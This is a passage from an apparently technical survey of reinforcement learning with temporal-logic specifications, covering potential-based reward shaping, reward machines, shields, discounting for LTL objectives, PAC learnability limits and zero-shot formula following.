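F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To shape with a formula, one can attach the potentials to the automaton states. For the key and the door, let the potential be 0 in q₀ (before the key), 0.5 in q₁ (after it) and 0 when the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts next to the key and needs two more moves to reach the door gets these rewards on top of the usual ones:

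| Move | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| takes the key | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| crosses an empty square | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 | −0.045 |
| reaches the door | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.405 |
| Total | | 0 |

The extra rewards add up to 0 however long the agent takes. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once in the discounted sum, so after T moves only γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. The agent gets an early reward for taking the key and loses it by the end. In the grid without a lock, a potential of 10 in q₁ would add 10 points at the key and subtract 10 at the door (without discounting). The useless detour would still earn 985 points, and the direct route would remain the best.

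The general proof is short. The best achievable value of taking action a in state s satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the same equation for the shaped problem, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, which means that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. The converse is in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* too: apart from rescaling, any other change to the rewards may make a suboptimal policy look best unless more is known about the environment.

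Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent given shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent that gets no shaping rewards but uses the potentials as its initial value estimates. Wrong advice therefore has the same effect as poor initial estimates, which experience can correct.

If the potential at the end of the episode were 1 instead of 0, the total shaping reward would be γ^T, and the agent would have an extra reason to finish quickly, by whatever means. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires all terminal states to have potential 0 when episodes are finite. If a nail ended the episode, stepping on one after taking the key would then earn a shaping reward of −0.5, the same as reaching the door. The difference between a good ending and a bad one therefore has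 to come from the original rewards.

### Reward machines

The automaton can also produce the original rewards. A reward machine is an automaton that emits a reward, or a whole reward function, at each step. In the key-and-door example, it might emit 1 on the transition from q₁ to q₂ and 0 otherwise. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) argue that someone has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent may as well see how it works. A reward machine can express loops, branches and orderings, but it has finitely many states, so it can't, for example, base rewards on an unlimited count of visits.

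An agent that can see the machine can also learn from what would have happened in other machine states. If the agent walks onto the door without the key, the machine stays in q₀ and gives no reward. But the agent can look up what would have happened in q₁, where the same move would have completed the task and earned 1. After each move, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) generates one such experience for every machine state and learns from all of them, so the agent can learn the way to the door before it finds the key. With tabular Q-learning, CRM still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

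In 2019, Camacho and colleagues introduced a way to compute potentials from the machine itself. The method treats the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose any transition, computes the value of each state, and uses the negative of that value as the state's potential. In one example, a robot must fetch coffee and deliver it without breaking decorations. With γ = 0.9, the state values are 0.9 before the robot has the coffee and 1 after. An ordinary step then earns 0.09 before the robot has the coffee and 0.1 after, while breaking a decoration, which ends the episode, earns 0.9 before and 1 after.

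In the long run, the agent gains nothing by breaking a decoration. Doing so earns 0.9 at once, and wandering forever without coffee earns the same discounted total, 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. But an agent that has never delivered coffee still gets a large immediate reward for breaking a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that giving good and bad endings different potentials would invalidate the guarantee.

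In their experiments, shaping helped Q-learning and CRM on grids but not in continuous environments. In one of these, the agent had to touch moving balls in a given order, and shaping made every method worse when one network had to learn ten tasks. CRM was more dependable, and with it a simulated cheetah that had to run back and forth between two points averaged 9 laps per 1,000 steps, more than with any other method. But CRM was unreliable when the cheetah had to pass a chain of points with a reward only at the end, because the imagined experiences rarely contained a reward either.

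### Advice for tasks that never end

The cleaning robot from the previous section has no final step, and discounting suits it poorly because it favours trash found now over a routine that finds more in the long run. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, by Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, instead maximizes the average reward per step, ρ. The value of an action becomes its differential value, which is the expected sum of all future rewards after subtracting ρ from each. The first version of the paper (2020) used an older algorithm called R-learning. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2021 uses differential Q-learning, which computes an error after each step,

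δ = r + max Q(s′, a′) − ρ − Q(s, a),

and moves both Q(s, a) and the estimate of ρ a little in the direction of δ.

The advice must be a safety formula, such as G human_visible. Jiang and colleagues translate it into an automaton and form its product with the environment. They then compute the almost-sure winning region W, the set of state-action pairs from which the agent can keep the probability of a violation at 0. One way is to discard every pair that might cause a violation at the next step, then repeatedly discard every pair that might lead to a state with no pairs left, until nothing changes. This requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

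A robot that can still see the person may already be outside W. If the person might step into a side room and the robot couldn't follow in time, the robot is in a losing position even though it has not yet violated the formula. Potentials that depend only on the automaton state would not reflect this, because that state shows only whether the person is visible now. In the key and door grid, where moves never fail, W for G ¬nail contains all moves from one nail-free square to another. If moves sometimes slipped sideways, W would also exclude many moves that pass next to a nail.

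The potential is

Φ(s, a) = C if (s, a) is in W, and d(s, a) otherwise,

where d can be any function whose values are below C. For the cleaning robot, C is 1 and d is minus the distance to the nearest state in W, so the robot also gets a hint about how to return to W.

The potential Φ depends on both the state and the action, so subtracting it from the action values can change which action ranks highest. Jiang and colleagues define the shaping reward as Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a), where a* is the best next action under the original rewards. They prove that the values Q̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a) solve the resulting equation. The agent can therefore recover the original best policy by choosing the action with the highest Q̂(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

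Suppose staying near the person has potential 1 and leaving has potential −1. If the estimates Q̂ start at 0, the sums Q̂ + Φ are 1 and −1, so the agent begins by following the advice. If the true values are 4 for staying and 5 for leaving, Q̂ approaches 3 and 6, the sums approach 4 and 5, and the agent learns to leave. If the true values were 5 and 4 instead, Q̂ would approach 4 and 5, and an agent that chose actions using Q̂ alone would leave when it should stay.

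The agent uses its current estimate of a* because a* isn't available in advance. The theorem identifies the right solution but does not prove that a neural network will find it.

In the experiments, the advice consists of invariants, which are formulas G p where p concerns only the current situation. The construction of W works for any safety formula, but safety formulas that aren't invariants generally give a potential that depends on the past, and the paper uses only potentials that don't. G ¬nail is an invariant. "Never touch the door before the key" is a safety property but not an invariant, because whether a visit to the door is allowed depends on what came before. F(key ∧ X F door) isn't a safety formula. The method can therefore express what the agent should avoid in the grid but not what it should fetch.

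### How a shield works

A shield uses almost the same winning region but enforces it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a shield from a safety automaton and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of how the environment can behave. Together they define a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the automaton ever enters an unsafe state. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still win afterwards, whatever the environment does.

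One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Its valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds, and an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, the valve could let in 6 litres and fill the tank before the agent could close it.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. With a post-posed shield, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself, so the shield has to stay on after training. Both designs interfere as little as the abstraction allows, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation that the agent could not prevent.

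Alshiekh and colleagues report that a simulated car without a shield still crashed into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. However, someone has to supply the shield's abstraction of the environment, and the guarantee no longer holds if the environment does something the abstraction rules out.

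### Shaping against shielding

Jiang and colleagues compared an agent without advice, one with shaping and one with a shield. They gave the last two the same advice, which was sometimes wrong, meaning that the best policy violates it.

| Task | Advice | Is it right? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, trash only in the kitchen | always stay in the kitchen | yes | Shielding was good from the start and shaping soon caught up. Both learned much faster than without advice. |
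| Cleaning, trash also in the corridor | always stay in the kitchen | no | Shaping learned to sweep the corridor too. Shielding never found the trash there. |
| Cleaning, trash only where a person has been | always keep the person visible | yes | Shielding did best. |
| Cleaning, trash also in the corridor | always keep the person visible; always stay in the corridor | no | Shaping did best. |
| Cart-pole | keep the cart between −2.4 and 2.4 | yes | Shaping and shielding both did far better than no advice. |
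| Cart-pole | keep the cart between −2 and 2 | no | Shaping did better than shielding. |

The cleaning robot could move up to three squares per step. In the kitchen tasks, each square that could get dirty had a probability between 1/20 and 1/10 of doing so per step, and a dirty square had a 0.2 chance of becoming clean on its own. The results are averages over 100 runs. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, or 100,000 when trash appeared only behind the person as they moved and rewards were rarer.

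The two pieces of advice in the fourth row conflict when the person leaves the corridor. A shield that enforced both would then allow no action, so Jiang and colleagues made the shield enforce only the advice about the person. Shaping can use both by adding their potentials.

In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. It earns 1 point per step while the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is between −2.4 and 2.4. Jiang and colleagues removed the usual reset, so an agent that left these limits could stay outside them indefinitely, and without advice it failed in most trials. They approximated W by predicting the cart's next position from its current speed, and this rough model was good enough for shaping to help.

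The same pattern appeared in a third environment, a 6 × 6 grid with a reward in one corner. The advice was to move only down or right, which works unless a wall blocks the way. Shielding did best without the wall, but with the wall it failed to reach the maximum average reward. Shaping still beat the agent without advice, and it did about as well as shaping with a distance-based potential that Ng and colleagues had designed by hand.

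The paper reports these results as learning curves, so the rankings are clearer than the size of the gaps. Shielding's failures are also partly expected, since a shield is meant to stop the agent from testing the advice. The evidence favours shaping for advice that might be wrong, and shielding for rules the agent must never break.

The wrong advice was also fairly mild. The kitchen did contain trash, and the cart-pole range was only 0.4 too narrow on each side. Jiang and colleagues leave deliberately harmful advice to future work, although their theorem covers any potential function.

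### Automaton rewards in deep reinforcement learning

Reward shaping from automata is now common in deep reinforcement learning, mostly for agents whose task is to satisfy the formula. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes its spread from reward machines to robots that walk and handle objects. *RLAF* (2025), on reinforcement learning from automaton feedback, uses it as a baseline for tasks with subgoals in a fixed order. The agent loses 0.1 per step, gains 10 for satisfying the formula, and gets a shaping reward when the automaton changes state.

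Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so researchers can try different ones. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) averages the potential over an agent's beliefs when the agent isn't sure which state the machine is in. An agent that is 80% sure it has just taken the key would have an expected potential of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and get a reward of 0.36 instead of 0.45.

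Potentials that depend only on the automaton state stay the same until the agent completes a subgoal, so they don't guide the agent toward the key. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of how close the agent is to making the next proposition true. If g is minus the distance to the key and c is a typical distance, the measure is g/(c + |g|), which always lies between −1 and 1. With c = 4, it is −0.43 at three squares from the key, −0.5 at four and −0.56 at five. If this measure is the potential and γ = 0.9, an agent four squares away earns about 0.11 extra reward for a step toward the key and 0 for a step away. A second term lowers the potential near things the agent should avoid, and the potential is 0 at every ending, good or bad.

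Combining several conditions is harder. For example, a robot arm that has to hold a cube at a certain position must make two propositions true at once. The usual rule scores the pair by whichever condition is further from being true, which draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target, where it satisfies neither condition. Cloete and colleagues have the user mark conditions that tend to last, such as holding an object, and the potential rewards progress on those first.

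With this shaping, success on the finite cube-handling tasks rose from near zero to between 75.7% and 97.1%. With two simulated drones, success reached 84.4% to 96.2%, while agents without shaping were still far from finished learning. Shaping made little difference for a four-legged robot moving between coloured zones or for an agent on a grid, where exploration was apparently not the obstacle. In a separate test, Cloete and colleagues found that potentials on automaton states alone were not enough, although these also leave the best policy unchanged.

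The same gap between the theorem and training appears in *RECREG* (2026), a study of shields for safety rules that an automaton can track. *RECREG* tested the automatic potentials from reward machines on a grid with bombs. With these potentials, one learning algorithm became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy, while another collapsed to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. A different shaping scheme, which rewards progress around the automaton's cycles, improved both safety and reward for the second algorithm.

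## What can be guaranteed when the formula is the whole objective?

When a formula is the agent's whole objective, the best policy is the one most likely to satisfy it. But learning algorithms maximize reward, so someone has to build a reward from the formula and show that the policy that maximizes this reward is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. Unlike the shaping rewards in the previous section, this reward is used without an original reward function that could correct its errors.

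### Rewarding visits to accepting states

The standard construction uses the product of the environment and an LDBA. A run satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often, so the agent gets a reward for each visit. Hasanbeig and colleagues and Hahn and colleagues developed versions of this idea, and *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents another. The details matter because ordinary discounting can favor the wrong policy.

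Suppose the agent already has the key and gets a single reward of 1 for reaching the door. A dry detour takes 100 steps and always works. A shortcut across a wet floor takes one step, but half the time the agent slides onto a nail and fails. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour's expected return is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 and the shortcut's is 0.5 × 0.99 ≈ 0.50. The agent takes the shortcut, although the detour is twice as likely to satisfy the formula.

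A discount factor above about 0.993 would reverse the ranking. But if the shortcut worked 99% of the time, the threshold would be about 0.9999. The right discount factor depends on probabilities that the agent doesn't know when it starts learning.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) uses two actions to illustrate a further problem with tasks that never end. Action A always leads to a region where the agent visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a region where it visits one at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, A earns 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50 and B earns 0.6/(1 − γ) = 60, so the agent accepts a 40% risk of failure in return for more frequent rewards. Raising γ doesn't help, because A's average reward per step is 0.5 and B's is 0.6. A γ below 2/3 would make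 the agent choose A, but it would also make the 100-step detour practically worthless.

### Discounting visits instead of steps

The remedy of Voloshin and colleagues is eventual discounting, the scheme that Bagatella and colleagues use in their exploration method. It discounts only visits to accepting states, each by a further factor of γ. A run that makes K visits in total therefore earns

1 + γ + … + γ^(K−1) = (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ),

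however far apart the visits are. Multiplied by 1 − γ, this gives a score of exactly 1 to every run that satisfies the formula and 1 − γ^K to a run that fails after K visits. The detour now scores 1 against 0.5 for the shortcut, and action A scores 1 against 0.6 for action B.

The remaining error comes from failing runs that visit accepting states before they fail. With γ = 0.99, a run that fails after 10 visits still scores 0.096. Let O_π be the expected number of such visits among the failing runs of policy π. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the satisfaction probability of the policy they select falls short of the best possible by at most

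2 log(1/γ) × (the largest O_π of any policy).

If no policy averages more than 5 such visits, the shortfall stays below about 0.10 with γ = 0.99 and below about 0.01 with γ = 0.999. This average always has a finite maximum when there are finitely many states and actions, but it may not when there are infinitely many possible policies, and then the bound gives no guarantee.

Even a finite maximum can be too large to be useful. Suppose the agent can choose between two circuits, each with one accepting visit per lap. It reaches the first with probability 0.95, failing otherwise, and is then safe forever. It can always reach the second, but there it hits a nail once in 10,000 laps on average. The second circuit's satisfaction probability is 0, because the agent will eventually hit the nail, but at γ = 0.99 it scores about 0.99, more than the first circuit's 0.95. The bound doesn't rule this out,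 because it only limits the shortfall to 2 log(1/0.99) × 10,000, or about 200, and a shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway. If the agent will only run 100 laps, however, the second circuit is the better choice, with a 99% chance of avoiding the nail.

Hahn and colleagues had reached essentially the same objective in 2018. They add a final state that the agent enters with probability 1 − ζ at each accepting transition, and maximize the probability of reaching it. A run with K accepting transitions gets there with probability 1 − ζ^K, which is the score above with ζ in place of γ. They prove that every ζ above some threshold gives an optimal policy, but the threshold depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies, and the agent doesn't know that gap. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory.

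In practice, ζ still has to be high. Hahn and colleagues built a 41-state test with two chains of states. One contains many accepting transitions but ends in failure, while the other contains none until it reaches a region that satisfies the formula forever. At low ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains as equally good after 20,000 episodes, because a failing run with 20 accepting transitions scores 1 − 0.5^20 at ζ = 0.5, which is within a millionth of 1. At higher ζ, it switched to the right chain, and at ζ = 0.9999 its estimate for the wrong chain fell to 0. Across 21 small test problems, a model checker with full access to the environment confirmed the satisfaction probabilities the method learned.

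Leaving out the discount between visits also makes learning less stable. Suppose an agent is stuck in a region without accepting states and all of its value estimates start at 1. Each update replaces an estimate of 1 with 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the estimates never fall to their true value of 0. Bozkurt and colleagues point out this problem. *RECREG*, which uses the same kind of discounting in its study of shields, has to add a condition on the environment so that the update has a unique solution.

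Bozkurt and colleagues avoid the trap with two discount factors, γ_B in accepting states and γ elsewhere. The agent gets a reward of 1 − γ_B in accepting states, and γ must approach 1 much faster than γ_B, so that

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0.

With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, for example, the detour scores about 0.99 against 0.50 for the shortcut, and action A scores about 0.99 against 0.60 for action B. As γ approaches 1, the value of any policy approaches its satisfaction probability. Estimates in a hopeless region now fall, but halving them takes almost 7,000 rounds of updates when γ = 0.9999.

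### Why Rabin automata do not convert in the same way

Deterministic Rabin automata would spare the agent the LDBA's free choice, but their acceptance rule doesn't translate into a single reward. Hahn and colleagues show this with four squares in a 2 × 2 block. In a version with charging pads, the agent starts in one corner, the opposite corner has a nail, and the other two corners have pads. The formula is

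(F G pad₁ ∨ F G pad₂) ∧ G ¬nail.

The agent can rest or go. Going moves it along its row or its column with equal probability. Going once and then resting satisfies the formula with certainty, because either move from the start leads to a pad.

The Rabin automaton has one pair of good and bad transitions for each pad. The older method rewards the good transitions of one pair and penalizes its bad ones, so someone must choose the pair in advance. If they choose the pair for pad₁, an agent that lands on pad₂ gets no reward for resting there, so it moves on and hits the nail half the time. Its chance of success x satisfies x = 1/2 + (1/2)(1/2)x, so x = 2/3. With an LDBA, the agent can see where it lands before it commits to a pad.

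The problem lies in the reward, and an agent that learns a model of the environment can still use a Rabin automaton. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) takes this approach.

### What finitely many samples cannot settle

All these constructions identify the right policy only if some parameter is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment. Yang and colleagues proved that no construction can remove this dependence.

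Their standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. For any ε and δ, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and may not depend on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues show that an algorithm can meet this standard for a formula exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a trace always determine whether the formula is true. "Reach the key within 200 steps" is finitary, but F key, G ¬nail and the whole key and door formula are not.

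The proof uses two environments, each like a room with two levers. In the first, each pull of the left lever opens the door with probability p, and each pull of the right lever opens a trapdoor with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second, the levers are swapped. The formula is F door, and in both rooms an agent that keeps pulling the correct lever satisfies it with probability 1.

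If p is one in a million, 1,000 pulls produce a telling event with probability 1 − 0.999999^1000 ≈ 0.1%. The other 99.9% of the time, the agent has seen exactly the same thing in both rooms and can only guess. Hedging doesn't help, because any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two rooms add up to 1, so no policy can be close to optimal in both. For δ below 1/2, this gives a minimum number of samples,

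N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is about 1.6 million pulls if p is one in a million and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. Since the agent doesn't know p, no fixed number of pulls is enough for every such room. The theorem holds even if the agent can use a simulator to sample any action in any state, so better exploration doesn't change this.

The same pair of rooms works for every formula that isn't finitary. Every such formula has a repeating pattern of events that gives one verdict if it continues forever, but the opposite verdict if a certain other pattern eventually replaces it. For example, nail-free steps satisfy G ¬nail if they continue forever, but a nail can still violate it after any number of them. Yang and colleagues relabel the states of the two environments with these patterns, which makes learning the formula as hard as finding the right lever.

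The theorem doesn't apply to discounted rewards, because discounting makes rare events nearly worthless. In the room with p at one in a million, an agent with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for opening the door can expect only about 0.0001, even if it always pulls the correct lever. Pulling the wrong lever, or none, is therefore within 0.01 of optimal. The guarantee holds, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will ever open the door. Average reward, which doesn't discount the distant future, has the same learnability problem as LTL.

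Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms, including those of Hahn and Bozkurt and their colleagues, on this pair of environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. The lower bound rises from 16 to 1,609 over that range. These results match the theorem's prediction, though the environments were designed to be difficult as part of the proof.

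### Getting a guarantee back

The simplest solution is to set a deadline. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that tabular problems need a number of samples roughly proportional to SAH³/ε², where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is the horizon. Doubling the deadline therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by about eight. A deadline also changes what counts as success. If the agent is allowed 1,000 pulls and p is one in a million, even the best policy opens the door only 0.1% of the time, so a policy that never touches a lever is again close to optimal.

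Discounted logics build a soft deadline into the formula. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each temporal operator has a random time limit. If F door expires with probability 0.01 at each step, the 100-step detour satisfies it with probability 0.37 and the wet shortcut with probability 0.50. Ordinary discounting gave the same scores, but the shortcut is now the correct answer because F no longer means "eventually". A person who wants this trade-off can state it explicitly in the formula, but F door can no longer express that speed is irrelevant.

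Another option is to keep the formula and assume more about the environment. Perez and colleagues assume a bound on the ε-recurrence time T. This is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent has entered a region it will never leave and has visited every state there twice. One can then infer the agent's long-run behavior from what it has already seen.

Their algorithm adapts R-MAX, which was also used in the advice experiments, by assuming that any state-action pair tried fewer than k times leads to certain success. It repeatedly follows the best policy under its current model for T steps, then updates the model. It stops once every pair that matters over T steps has been tried at least k times. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy it returns is within 6ε of optimal. The number of samples is polynomial in the parameters, provided T is counted as one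 of them.

The guarantee still requires a very large number of samples. One test used a small grid with a trap, where the agent had to keep visiting two squares forever. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. For these values, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair to guarantee that the policy is within 0.3 of optimal. The program took about 40 minutes. Every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal, and far fewer samples were usually enough in a second test, so the bound is probably very loose.

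Someone who doesn't know T might know the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min, which Brázdil and colleagues assumed in an earlier algorithm. Perez and colleagues show that this also limits T:

T ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the 12-state example with p_min = 0.2, the limit is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19. Knowing p_min makes the problem learnable in principle, but the resulting guarantee has little practical use even on a grid this small.

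Ashok and colleagues also rely on a known p_min, but their method doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy in advance. It returns a policy and an error bound when its time runs out. Yang and colleagues note that the bound may be 1, in which case it guarantees nothing.

### Learning in the limit

The theorem rules out a guarantee after finitely many samples, but an agent can still become optimal eventually. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves this by translating formulas into average rewards.

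Rewards that depend only on the current transition aren't enough. The paper's example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once,

¬petrol U (petrol ∧ X G ¬petrol).

A car that visits the station once and then stays at home forever earns the same long-run average reward as one that never leaves home, because a single trip doesn't affect the average. No choice of rewards without memory can therefore make only the first policy optimal. A reward machine can, because it tracks visits to the station and gives a reward of 1 per step at home only after exactly one visit.

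The general translation has to work without knowing which transitions are possible. Its reward machine therefore records every transition the agent has seen and gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows a fixed routine that, based on the transitions seen so far, satisfies the formula forever. If a new transition shows that the routine can fail, the machine no longer counts it as satisfying the formula. A policy within ε of the best average reward is then also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. This record can make the machine very large. With 10 product states and 2 actions, there are 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 conceivable transitions, so the machine can have more than 2^200 states. If the possible transitions are known in advance, it needs only about as many states as the automaton.

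To learn the average-reward policy, the agent solves a series of discounted problems. Round k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and an error tolerance of 1/k, and it may fail with probability 1/k². The failure probabilities sum to less than 2, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail and every policy from some round on is optimal. But the agent can't tell when it has reached that round, so the result doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues.

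*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) obtains the same kind of guarantee without using average rewards. It works in stages, each with its own PAC guarantee, and uses cautious estimates of the transition probabilities to learn how to reach a target set. The method also applies to LTL tasks, since these reduce to reaching suitable regions of the product. It too produces only optimal policies after a final stage.

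Most of the methods above reset the agent to a starting state after each episode, which is awkward for a robot that has to learn during a single unending run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for resets, but only for formulas φ equivalent to F φ, which no finite sequence of mistakes can violate. G F blue ∧ G F green qualifies, and so does F(key ∧ X F door). Adding G ¬nail disqualifies the running example, because one nail would violate the formula permanently and the agent can't start again.

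They also assume that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other, or a slightly weaker version of this. That excludes the room with the trapdoor. Even then, an ordinary product can trap the agent in part of the automaton, so they construct a reward machine that always leaves a way back. The agent learns with differential Q-learning, the average-reward method that Jiang and colleagues used for the cleaning robot. In their tests, this method reliably found optimal policies, including in cases where earlier methods failed without resets. It can also treat the formula as a constraint and maximize a separate reward among the policies that satisfy it.

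### Consequences for neural networks

The theorem implies that a successful training run doesn't prove that the policy is nearly optimal for "always" or "eventually" in an unknown environment. It is about the worst environment, so it doesn't predict that a neural agent will fail on a particular task. For example, if each lever worked half the time, the lower bound would be three pulls. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer hand-written discounted rewards, which are easier to learn only because they ignore whatever happens late or rarely.

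Most of the positive results also do not apply to deep learning. The PAC algorithm of Perez and colleagues and the 2024 translation both assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes a robot with continuous joint angles. Kazemi and colleagues note that most discounted algorithms become unstable as the discount factor approaches 1, and that a network may be unable to distinguish the best action from the next best when their values are very close. For the wet shortcut that works 99% of the time, γ = 0.9999 gives the detour a lead of only about 0.00015. A network whose estimates are off by 0.001 could easily rank the shortcut above the detour. Eventual discounting would widen the lead to 0.01, but would lose the stabilizing effect of discounting at every step.

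Voloshin and colleagues tried eventual discounting with neural policies in a continuous world of coloured zones and in a simple driving simulator, where a car had to circle a track forever without crashing. The agents' paths showed them behaving as the formulas specified. The researchers relied on these paths because they consider computing a policy's satisfaction probability an open problem in continuous settings. A few clean laps are good evidence that the car can drive the track, but they aren't enough to distinguish a policy that never crashes from one that crashes once in 10,000 laps.

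That difference doesn't matter for many robots, because nobody will run them for that long. If a robot's working life is 1,000 steps, "no nail for 1,000 steps" loses nothing compared with G ¬nail, and test runs can estimate the probability of satisfying the 1,000-step version.

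## How can one agent follow formulas it was never trained on?

An agent trained on one formula has a policy that takes the state of that formula's automaton as an input. The state q₁ means "the door is still to come" only in the automaton for the key and the door. If the person wants a cookie instead of the key, the automaton changes and the agent has to learn again. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that needs retraining whenever the list of items to collect changes.

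To follow a new formula zero-shot (without further training), the agent needs a task description that means the same thing in every formula.

### Three early answers

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, trained an agent on a fixed set of formulas at once. Their method, LPOPL, relies on progression, which rewrites a formula after each step so that it states only what remains to be done. Once the agent has the key, F(key ∧ X F door) becomes F door. Once it has a cookie, so does F(cookie ∧ X F door). LPOPL lists every formula that can arise in this way and learns separate action values for each, so these two tasks need three sets of values. After each step it updates all of them:

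Q_ψ(s, a) ← Q_ψ(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q_ψ′(s′, a′) − Q_ψ(s, a)].

Here ψ′ is what remains of ψ after the step, α is the learning rate, and r is 1 if the step completes ψ and 0 otherwise. If the agent reaches the door by chance while looking for the key, it improves its values for F door. CRM uses the same idea for reward machines.

With tabular values, LPOPL converges to an optimal policy for every task in the set. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a neural version on ten crafting tasks in grids inspired by Minecraft, such as making a bed from wood and grass. It learned 27 value functions and reached the best possible reward, while methods that learned one skill per proposition ended with less. They then removed unnecessary ordering constraints from the tasks. For example, an agent making a bed can collect the grass before or after the wood. This raised the number of value functions to 34 and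 the best possible reward by 8%.

In the worst case, the number of subtasks grows exponentially with the formula's length. A formula outside the set has no value function, so the agent must still train on it.

Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, removed the need for a fixed set of formulas. They trained one small recurrent network (one with a memory that it updates at each step) for each operator and each proposition, and connected copies in the shape of the formula. For F key ∧ G ¬nail, the ∧ network is at the top, the F and G networks are below it, and the key, ¬ and nail networks are further down. At each step, information flows down the tree and back up, and the state of the top network determines the action. All copies of F share the same weights, so training on thousands of formulas pushes the F network toward a computation that works wherever F appears.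 To handle a new formula, the agent connects copies of the trained networks in that formula's shape, without further training.

The tests used two domains. In Symbol, which has no map, the agent writes a sequence of symbols that satisfies the formula. In Craft, it moves around a small grid and picks things up. The table shows the share of formulas the agent carried out without error.

| | Training formulas | New, 1–10 elements | New, 10–15 elements | New, 15–20 elements |
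|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol, composed network | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Symbol, agent that never receives the formula | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Craft, composed network | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Craft, agent that never receives the formula | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The Symbol results are more convincing evidence of zero-shot execution than the Craft results. In Craft, an agent with no information about its task still succeeded on almost half of the shorter new formulas, so the composed network's 0.67 is weaker evidence than it seems.

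In Symbol, success on new formulas of the same length rose from 65% after training on 1,000 formulas to 90% after training on 10,000. Kuo and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve and predicted nearly 100% success at about 24,000. That prediction doesn't cover longer formulas, where the drop to 0.39 suggests that the parts had not fully learned what the operators mean. *Compositional RL Agents That Follow Language Commands in Temporal Logic* (Kuo, Barbu and Katz, 2021) later extended the approach to continuous states and actions.

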